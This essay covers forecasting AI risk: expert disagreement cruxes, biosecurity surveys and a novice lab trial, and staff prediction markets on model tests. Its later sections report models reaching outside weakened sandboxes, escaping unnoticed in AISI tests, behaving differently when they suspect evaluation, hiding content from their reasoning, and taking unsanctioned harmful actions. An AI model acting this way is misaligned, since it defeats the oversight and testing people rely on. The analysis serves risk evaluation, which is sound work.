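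The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a forum and held video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other side's position and then suggest cruxes. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions.

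Neither group persuaded the other. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention politicians and the public were giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The gap also wasn't due to disagreement over whether a few remote survivors would remain. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

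Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in similar projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

One of the best cruxes was whether, before 2030, METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Forecasters could disagree about what counts as avoiding shutdown. It might be enough for a system to rent servers from several companies and restart itself when one copy goes down, or it might have to break into secure computers and defend itself there. People who read the condition differently would give different forecasts even if they agreed about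 what AI will be able to do.

### When an answer brings people together

Value of information measures how much one person expects to learn. To find out whether an answer would narrow a disagreement, the institute used a second measure, value of discrimination. Suppose a safety researcher and a product manager give these estimates about a crux like METR's:

| | Safety researcher | Product manager |
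|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of a yes | 40% | 10% |
| Estimate if yes | 26% | 6% |
| Estimate if no | 16% | 0.4% |

They are now 19 percentage points apart. A yes would leave them 20 points apart and a no about 15.6. To weigh the two answers, we need a single probability of a yes, and the institute takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Here the odds are 0.67 and 0.11, which gives a compromise of 21%. The expected gap after the answer is

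0.21 × 20 + 0.79 × 15.6 ≈ 16.5 points,

so the question should close about 13% of the disagreement. The formal version replaces the gap in percentage points with the expected logarithmic score that each person would lose by keeping their own estimate if the other's were right. In this case it gives a slightly smaller reduction, about 10%. Value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the expected one, and it is negative when the answer should drive people further apart.

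The gap narrows only because the two employees disagree about how likely a yes is. Each person's estimates after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, must average to their current estimate. If both gave a yes the same probability, the researcher's average would stay at 20% and the manager's at 1%, so the expected gap would be at least the current 19 points. The same holds for the formal measure.

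If worried and unworried staff make the same forecasts for 2030, no single question about 2030 can be expected to narrow their disagreement, though both groups might still learn a great deal from the answer. A company that wants their views to converge needs questions about events that the two groups forecast differently and would interpret in compatible ways.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the METR question would narrow the gap between the sceptic and the concerned participant in the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by only about 5%. Sceptics would become more worried if testers demonstrated the abilities, and concerned participants would become less worried if several more years of progress passed without such a finding.

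Some people expected to learn more than that suggests. At least half the people in each group had a question worth 5% to 10% or more of the maximum. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, 5% is substantial. A question would reach it if, for example, it had a 20% chance of an answer that cut their estimate to about 6%.

### Why the camps wanted different evidence

The questions each camp valued most were mostly different. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment and whether research on it was succeeding. The sceptics preferred questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which often come up in public debate, were weak cruxes for both groups.

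The ratings in *Conditional Trees* follow a similar pattern, although the samples were small and the eight sceptical superforecasters had also taken part in the collaboration. The best question for the experts was whether a highly capable and aligned AI system would exist by 2070, but it was one of the less useful questions for the superforecasters. On average, the superforecasters would become slightly less worried if no such system existed. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took its absence as a sign that nobody had built highly capable AI. Someone who expects such AI well before 2070 would take the same answer as a sign that alignment had failed.

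These preferences reflect differences about what counts as evidence. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the history of more intelligent species driving others extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to rely on theory about what a capable AI system would do. A demonstration of dangerous behaviour matters much more to someone who doubts that theory than to someone who accepts it and so already expected the demonstration.

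Readers of a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute drew opposite lessons from this. One argued that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, while sceptics can simply point out that no such break has happened before. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against this argument. The reply has some force, but forecasters with good records on ordinary change may still misjudge whether a break with the past is coming.

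### What would remain after 2030

The collaborators may have missed questions that would close more than 5% of the gap, and Rosenberg and colleagues invited readers to propose some. Several questions together could also close more of it than any one of them. The researchers didn't ask how the answers were related, so they couldn't work out the combined effect. Two questions that both depend on how quickly AI improves would together close less of the gap than two independent ones.

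But much of the disagreement seems to concern what happens after 2030. Both camps thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in wellbeing. Two people can agree on nearly everything visible in 2030 and still disagree about whether such an outcome is 20 or 400 years away.

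An AI developer whose staff are divided in this way shouldn't expect a few years of test results to produce a consensus. It will have to make decisions while the disagreement continues, and it can reasonably expect near-term questions to do no more than shift some people's views by a useful amount.

Both measures also depend entirely on what people say they would believe, so a question with no connection to catastrophe can score well in a group that shares a mistaken theory of how AI goes wrong. In the collaboration, for example, one of the most informative cruxes for each camp was whether other people in that camp would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants expect people they trust to react to new evidence. It is therefore reasonable for an individual to care about the question, but if everyone watches everyone else, a group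 could become much more or less worried without learning anything about AI.

Most of the collaboration's questions resolve by 2030, and a crux about a virology test, from a later study, has already resolved. Once a question resolves, researchers can ask participants for new estimates and check whether they moved as far as participants had said they would, which would show how well people predict their own reactions. Researchers can test whether high-scoring questions make forecasts of the target outcome more accurate only if they can observe that outcome. The institute has run a version of conditional trees on baseball games, where the final result is known the same day.

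## A virology test, a laboratory trial and forecasts of epidemic risk

The crux about a virology test comes from a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran between December 2024 and February 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic was, and how their estimates would change if language models gained certain abilities. Within months, a model turned out to have one of those abilities. Later in 2025, the institute asked another panel to forecast the result of a laboratory trial, then questioned them again after they had seen it.

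### A test that resolved early

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains questions on how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer language model's results, describes the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Experts scored only 21.1% on the questions that don't need images. An essay by a co-author of the later trial, METR (2026), reports that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities.

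The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert surveyed gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts then considered thirteen abilities that language models might have by early 2026. If a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, the median estimate rose to 1.5%. Some of the other abilities raised it by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'.

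Most participants thought that no model would match the top team until after 2030. In April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, found that o3 already could. In July TIME reported that Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the survey, had been testing AI systems for this ability without the forecasters' knowledge. The forecasters also had to guess how well the virologists would do. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers compared models with human teams only after seeing the survey's findings.

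An expert who gave both median answers must have put the chance of a match by early 2026 at 20% or less, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. After o3 matched the top team, this expert should have raised their forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%, unless they learned something else at the same time.

The 1.5% probably depends partly on what kind of world the experts imagined, so we can't treat it as the effect of the test score alone. An expert who expects a result after 2030, and has to imagine it in early 2026, may picture a world in which AI is advancing much faster in every part of biology. An ordinary commercial model passed in April 2025, and a less alarming explanation is that troubleshooting questions suit language models better than the experts had supposed. Someone who accepts that explanation can reasonably stay well below 1.5%.

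TIME's headline nevertheless presented the fivefold increase as the experts' prediction about today's AI. The experts had given that estimate for a situation most of them thought was years away, and nobody had yet asked them for a new one after it arrived. TIME reported that the institute planned to survey them again, but the institute does not appear to have published the results.

### What safeguards would change

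The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards, but for a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% without new safeguards and 0.4% with two sets of them. In the first set, AI companies would keep the weights of the most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In the second, major economies would require companies that make genetic material to order to screen their customers and orders. TIME's article presents the 0.4% as a reduction from the 1.5%, but the experts didn't estimate the effect of safeguards in the scenario where a model had passed the VCT.

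The experts' risk estimate was slightly lower if half of non-experts could make influenza (1.25%) than if a model matched top virologists on a written test (1.5%). This is surprising, because the first would be a much more direct danger. The difference may be noise, but the experts seem to have assumed that a model that did that well on the test would also give amateurs a lot of practical help.

### Novices in a laboratory

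Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 their non-profit, Active Site, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use language models as well. The models included o3, which had matched the virologists, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

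The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

Before the results were available, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these two figures. The table shows their median forecasts, taken from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

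| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the result, even though they knew the work best. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The gap could also be due to chance, because there were only 17 virologists and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

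If the true success rate with language models had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have succeeded, so four successes is strong evidence against the median forecast but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis added after the trial, they combined all five tasks and estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with models did better at 16 of 17 steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

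A question that asked only whether language models help novices could therefore have resolved either way. On the main measure the answer was no, but among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. A question that referred to the main measure would have avoided this ambiguity, because the researchers named that measure before the trial began. However, they lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial ended, though before they knew which participants had used language models. The change was defensible because the original mark was too strict for the materials provided. A forecasting question based on a trial still needs a rule for such changes, or forecasters may be scored on a different measure from the one they predicted.

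### Stating updates in advance

Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to estimate the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%.

Active Site wanted an advance record of how different trial results would change such estimates. People who learn a surprising result can usually find a reason why it doesn't matter. A forecaster who has already written that a result would double the risk must either raise their estimate if that result occurs or explain what else has changed. Advance estimates also show how much weight people give to a trial before they have a result to defend or dismiss.

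The estimates that Parry and colleagues published are for an imagined repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models.

| Success rate with language models in the repeat | Median estimate of outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the middle row, only 5% of the internet-only group succeed, so language models make success five times as likely, and the risk of an outbreak roughly doubles. That could be reasonable if, for example, novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3%, and accidents and people who already have the skills account for the other 0.2. Five times as many capable novices would then bring the total to 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7%, and ten times as many would bring it to 1.2%, close to the panel's answer for a 50% success rate.

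Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the real result. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 forecasters lowering their estimates, 30 leaving them unchanged and nine raising them. If those who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial result may not fully explain either the drop or the narrower range of estimates in the second survey. Parry and colleagues interpret the narrower range as growing consensus.

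The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately differed little from the others. Their median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, but more than half did not lower theirs.

The hypothetical estimates are also hard to reconcile with what the panel first expected. Before the result, the median forecaster thought that 27% of the group with language models would succeed in 2025. A hypothetical success rate of 25% a year later should not have alarmed that person, yet it raised the median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. The increase makes more sense for someone who knows the real figure was 5%. Medians of separate questions don't have to be consistent, but people may also be raising their estimates of risk because the success rates in the questions go up. An organiser can check for this by also asking how likely each result is and seeing whether the answers are consistent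 with the forecaster's current estimate.

### Why the later estimate was not 1.5%

When the trial panel estimated the risk at 0.3%, a model had already passed the test that was supposed to raise that risk to 1.5%.

| | Virology test survey | Trial survey |
|---|---|---|
| When | December 2024 to February 2025 | August 2025 or later |
| Whose median | 46 experts | 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists |
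| Event in 2028 | Epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage |
| Median estimate | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Estimate if AI does well | 1.5% if it matches the top team on the VCT | 0.7% if 25% of novices with models succeed |

We can't conclude that the experts failed to update as they had said they would, because the surveys had different panels. The middle half of the trial panel's answers also ranged from 0.005% to 1%, so the median depends heavily on who takes part. By a rough calculation, another 77 people from the same pool could easily have produced a median anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%. Chance could therefore hide a modest increase in estimated risk, but probably not an increase to 1.5%, although the two panels may also have come from different pools.

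The definitions make the lack of an increase harder to explain, because the trial survey also counted outbreaks that kill fewer people but do great economic damage, which should raise its estimate. The target year doesn't explain it either, since both surveys asked about 2028. If anything, o3 passed the VCT almost a year earlier than the experts had to imagine, which left more time for people to misuse such models.

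In other cases, the definition can change the number a lot. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers only epidemics that lone attackers cause. It estimates that the annual risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make influenza and also helped with planning attacks.

Safeguards are a more promising explanation. The experts thought that strong safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in the influenza scenario, and by mid-2025 developers were adding protections against biological misuse. Someone who expected those protections to work could accept that o3 had passed the VCT and still give an estimate near 0.3%. But only some of the measures assumed in the 0.4% estimate were in place. When TIME published its article, the law did not require companies that make genetic material to screen orders. The trial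 is also hard to compare with the outbreak forecasts, because its participants used models without safety classifiers, while the forecasts concern a world with whatever protections exist in 2028.

Some members of the trial panel may not have known about o3's score, in which case their 0.3% estimate doesn't show how they would react to it. Still, a panel containing many specialists put the risk far below 1.5% after a model passed, so the conditional estimate was a poor guide to what a broadly similar group would believe once the condition came true. A company that wants to know whether its staff update as they said they would should ask the same people an identically worded question before and after the condition is met, and state which safeguards to assume.

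### Written tests and trials as proxies

Language models can help novices a great deal on biology tests without helping them much in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without on a set of computer-based tests that included the VCT. The samples were small, and only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, but the results differ greatly from the trial's.

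Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests overstate the practical benefit because experts write the questions. An expert gives the model the relevant details in the right terms and can spot a bad answer, whereas a novice may leave out the crucial fact, believe a wrong answer and not know what to ask next. They also suggest that video may teach hands-on skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better than text.

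Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later found that bad advice was a larger part of the problem than the original analysis suggested. They studied participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, together with researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation. One core task began with a planning step that people could complete at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language model group who chose the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Those who planned correctly may have been more capable in other ways, so better advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41%.

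The distinction matters for any forecast about 2028. If most novices failed because of poor manual skill, better language models would help them little, and the 2025 result would stay relevant for years. The result will go out of date as models improve if wrong answers stopped many of them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The forecasters who lowered their estimates to 0.2% did not have this information. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on inexperience for protection at all, because in their view the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

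The reanalysis also shows that better-written tests could close part of the gap. A test built from the muddled questions novices asked would measure practical help more closely than one built from experts' questions, and a developer could run it on every new model. Developers are already trying to make their tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, on the grounds that tests using the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

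Trials will remain too slow for most release decisions. METR reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the VCT. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using written tests for each release in between. This approach works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

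Written tests are most useful when models fail them, because a model that can't answer troubleshooting questions is unlikely to turn a novice into a virologist. METR notes that companies used to rely on poor scores to help rule out danger. Models now outperform experts on most of these tests, and a high score shows only that the test can no longer help rule out danger. Trials are most informative when they find that a model helps. If a quarter of novices completed the core tasks with a language model and hardly any did without one, it would be hard to dismiss the result as a quirk of the questions. A trial that finds no benefit is less reassuring, because participants may have used the models badly or had too little time. It also provides little evidence about whether AI would help a trained biologist, who starts much closer to being able to cause an epidemic.

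There seems to be no published repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Active Site has said it is committed to running more trials, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing larger effects as something future studies could find. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' panel predicted that 7% of novices with language models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Half the panel's forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, only exactly five successes would fall in that range.

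The panel evidently considered a 25% success rate in 2026 very unlikely, so its members would have expected a repeat to have little value of information. But they based that view on the mistakes of mid-2025 models, and the experts in the earlier survey had predicted that a model would pass the VCT about five years later than one did. Forecasters could easily learn more from a repeat than they expect.

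## Test results on model behaviour as forecasting questions

A laboratory trial with novices can take more than a year, but a developer can test a new model's behaviour in days. Staff forecasts of the results can therefore resolve before the company decides whether to release the model. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, include a result that staff could have forecast.

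Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rate was 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests.

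### A question for a staff market

Suppose Anthropic had opened a market to its staff on 1 October. It could have asked:

> When the testing team runs the weakened-sandbox test on the final version of Claude Mythos 5.2, will the model use credentials or files from outside the sandbox in fewer than 5% of runs? The team will use the copy of the test stored on 1 October 2026 and run every scenario ten times. The model will have its standard tools and instructions, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. If the model refuses the task, the run counts as one without outside access. The team's written report, due by 9 November, determines the answer. If the company drops or changes the test, a named outside evaluator will run the stored copy by 31 December. If the evaluator cannot do so, the question is void.

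Most of this wording fixes details that could change the answer while the model's behaviour stayed the same:

- The test version matters because engineers might close a gap in the sandbox, which would lower the rate for any model.
- So does the mix of scenarios. Suppose a model goes outside the sandbox in 10% of the scenarios that make it tempting and 0.5% of the others. If 27% of the scenarios are tempting, the overall rate is about 3.1%. If 60% are, it is 6.2%.
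- The model's settings need fixing because one model can come in several forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards.
- A team that developed the model could run the test several times and report the best result, so the question names a separate team and a single report.
- The company might drop the test if early results looked bad. Suppose the true chance of a rate below 5% is 70%, and the company would drop the test in half the cases where the rate was higher. If dropping it made the question void, 70% of cases would end in yes and 15% in no, so forecasters would get the best expected score by reporting 70/85, or 82%. The outside evaluator is there to prevent this.

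The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a different sandbox test on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Its researchers told models to try to escape. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in the weakest sandbox 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 16%.

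The question "Will sandbox escapes become less common?" could have resolved either way, depending on which test was used. Anthropic's test measured how often the model went outside the sandbox, while AISI's measured whether it could escape unnoticed when told to. AISI's test is closer to the METR question about self-copying.

The threshold needs care too. Staff who knew Opus 5.5's rate was 3.3% might have wanted to ask whether Mythos 5.2 would beat that rate. But in 500 independent runs, a model with a true rate of 3.3% could easily score from 1.7% to 4.9%, so the answer would depend largely on luck. The organiser could instead ask for the probability that the rate falls in each of several bands, such as below 2%, 2% to 5%, 5% to 20% and above 20%.

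### Why a good result may not carry over

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and breaks the rules in 1% of those, but breaks them in 53% of the runs it takes for real work. Its overall rate is

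0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 53% ≈ 3.1%,

the same as the rate Anthropic measured. The 96% comes from a different test, so this is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves that way. But if suspicion was as common in the sandbox test, the 3.1% can't rule it out.

A forecasting question about evaluation awareness has to specify which measure it uses, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the share of transcripts in Anthropic's audits in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. That share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a broader measure, and reports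 that an earlier model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Awareness could make the result look worse. In July 2026 Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that believes nobody is real may do things in a test that it would avoid elsewhere. However, Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it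 said that doing so would harm real people.

Even specialists with access to the evidence disagree about why newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* reported in October 2026, before the release of Mythos 5.2, that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

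Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A question can allow for some of this by counting outside access even if the model wrote that the files were fake, so that a developer can't explain away every bad run.

Good results are harder to deal with. The organiser could ask for a separate rate in runs where the model showed no suspicion, but if the model suspected a test in 96% of 500 runs, only 20 would remain. Even if none of those 20 showed outside access, the true rate could be as high as 14%. The model may also leave its suspicion out of its written reasoning. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill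 and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

A more useful question may be how much the rate changes when the test becomes more realistic. The testing team could build one set of scenarios from records of real work and another in the usual way, with the same restrictions in both. Staff would forecast whether the rate will be at least two percentage points higher in the realistic set. A "no" is reassuring only if the model suspected a test less often in the realistic set, so the team should also report how often it suspected one in each set.

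Besides suspicion, another reason for caution is that real users will put a model in situations that no test included. AISI mentions both problems when discussing its own results. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that developers should rely mainly on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. A company could therefore add a question about how often an auditor will find the same behaviour during the first month of internal use. The answer would come too late for the decision to start internal use, but could inform a wider release. Real use can expose failures that a sandbox test misses, such as the unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in October.

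### Staff who can change the answer

Some of the staff betting on a test result also train the model, so they can influence the result in a way that most people betting on an election cannot. Someone who had bet on a rate below 5% could add training examples that resemble the sandbox scenarios. The model might then stay inside that sandbox but remain just as likely to get round other restrictions. The forecast would be correct, but the result would no longer be good evidence of the model's general behaviour.

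This can happen without a market or any dishonesty. A team that wants its model released already has a strong reason to improve the score, and a $50 prize adds little to it. An employee who forecasts a bad result could profit by delaying a fix, which is more worrying. Even a small prize seems hard to justify if it gives someone a reason to leave a model less safe.

The simplest protection is to open the question after training ends and before anyone runs the test. That leaves only a few days for forecasting, but the people who trained the model can take part without being able to change it. They must still have no say over the test scenarios or whether a revised version is released. If the company wants earlier forecasts, it can make those people ineligible for prizes, but it should still ask for their forecasts because they probably know the most.

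An outside team could also write new scenarios after training ends. If the model goes outside the sandbox in 3% of the familiar scenarios and 15% of equally difficult new ones, the developer has probably trained it to pass the test more than to respect restrictions. Staff could forecast the difference between the two rates, which is harder to reduce by training on the familiar scenarios.

### Tests that wear out

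SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of whether AI can fix faults in real software. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in February that the test had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A question written in 2025 about whether a model would reach a certain score could still resolve cleanly, but the model might reach that score partly from memory, or miss it because correct solutions were marked wrong.

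The sandbox test may become less informative because Mythos 5.2's rate is already down to 3.1%. Staff who expect another low rate will learn little from seeing one, though a return to 39% would still be an important warning. The virology test stopped being reassuring once models passed it, and the sandbox test would also become less useful if every model learned to recognise it.

An organiser can plan for this by storing the test, keeping it out of training data and naming an auditor who can void the question if many scenarios have leaked. When the developer replaces the test, it should run the old and new tests on the same model at least once. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a change in the rate comes from the model or the new scenarios.

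### What staff can forecast well

Despite these problems, test results suit a staff prediction market better than most catastrophe-related subjects. They arrive within weeks, and staff know more about what affects them than anyone knows about extinction. For example, staff are familiar with the training data, the behaviour of early versions and the fixes that worked on previous models.

Test results also come often. If a company asks forecasters to predict the results of ten tests on each of five models, each forecaster gets fifty scores in about a year. Results for the same model tend to be correlated, so these scores provide less information than fifty independent questions would, but they would still show who is consistently overconfident about the company's own models. Forecasters who predict test results well may not predict catastrophe well, since near-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament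 was unrelated to forecasts for 2100.

Large forecasting errors would be informative even if the test were a poor proxy. If staff had expected Mythos 5.2 to go outside the sandbox in about 25% of scenarios, a result of 3.1% would mean that the training had worked better than they expected, that the test had changed or that the model had recognised that it was being tested. Managers would have good reason to find out which before the release. A company that can't predict its model's behaviour in a familiar test should be less confident about predicting it in new situations.

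### From a test score to harm

To use a score as evidence about catastrophe, someone has to estimate how much harm a given score implies. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to do this. They developed it for cyberattacks and intend it to work for biological weapons and loss of control over AI as well. It has six steps:

1. Choose a specific scenario in which AI leads to harm.
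2. Break it into a chain of events, and list the numbers needed to calculate the risk: how often the chain starts, how likely each event is to follow and how much damage results.
3. Estimate those numbers for a world with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that provide evidence about the numbers AI could change.
5. Ask experts what each number would be at a given score. They give a most likely value and a range.
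6. Draw values at random from those ranges many times to produce a distribution for the total harm.

The output could be a statement that if a model scores above some level, annual damage will probably exceed $1 billion. A company could compare this estimate with a limit it had set in advance. American aviation rules already set such a limit, requiring failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

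In this example, a company uses a model for 10,000 jobs a year in which the model could get round a restriction. Two experts see the same test results and estimate the probability that the model does so and the probability that, if it does, its action causes at least $1 million of damage before anyone stops it. All the numbers are invented except the 3.1%.

| | Test result | Expert A | Expert B |
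|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model gets round the restriction | 3.1% in the sandbox test | 1% | 6% |
| Chance that this causes $1 million of damage | Monitors miss 5% of bad actions in tests | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Expected costly incidents a year | | 0.01 | 1.2 |

Expert A thinks the weakened sandbox makes breaking the rules unusually easy, so the real rate will be lower. Expert B thinks the model behaved well because it suspected a test. They also disagree about how much damage an undetected action usually does. A calculates 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.01 incidents a year, or one a century, while B expects more than one a year.

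The experts' totals differ by a factor of 120. The score fell from 39% to 3.1%, a factor of about 13, so even if both experts scaled their first estimate in proportion to the score, the improvement since Mythos 5 would matter much less than their disagreement over what the score means. A staff market could forecast the 3.1% and the 5% very accurately without settling any of that disagreement.

Later evidence could settle part of the disagreement between A and B. A expects the model to get round a restriction 100 times in a year of use and B expects 600, and an auditor with good logs could tell which was closer. A year without a costly incident would favour A's total over B's by about three to one. But if the harm were a catastrophe, which both experts would consider far less likely, a year without one would be almost no evidence for either total. They would still have to rely on judgement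 to estimate how likely misconduct is to lead to catastrophe.

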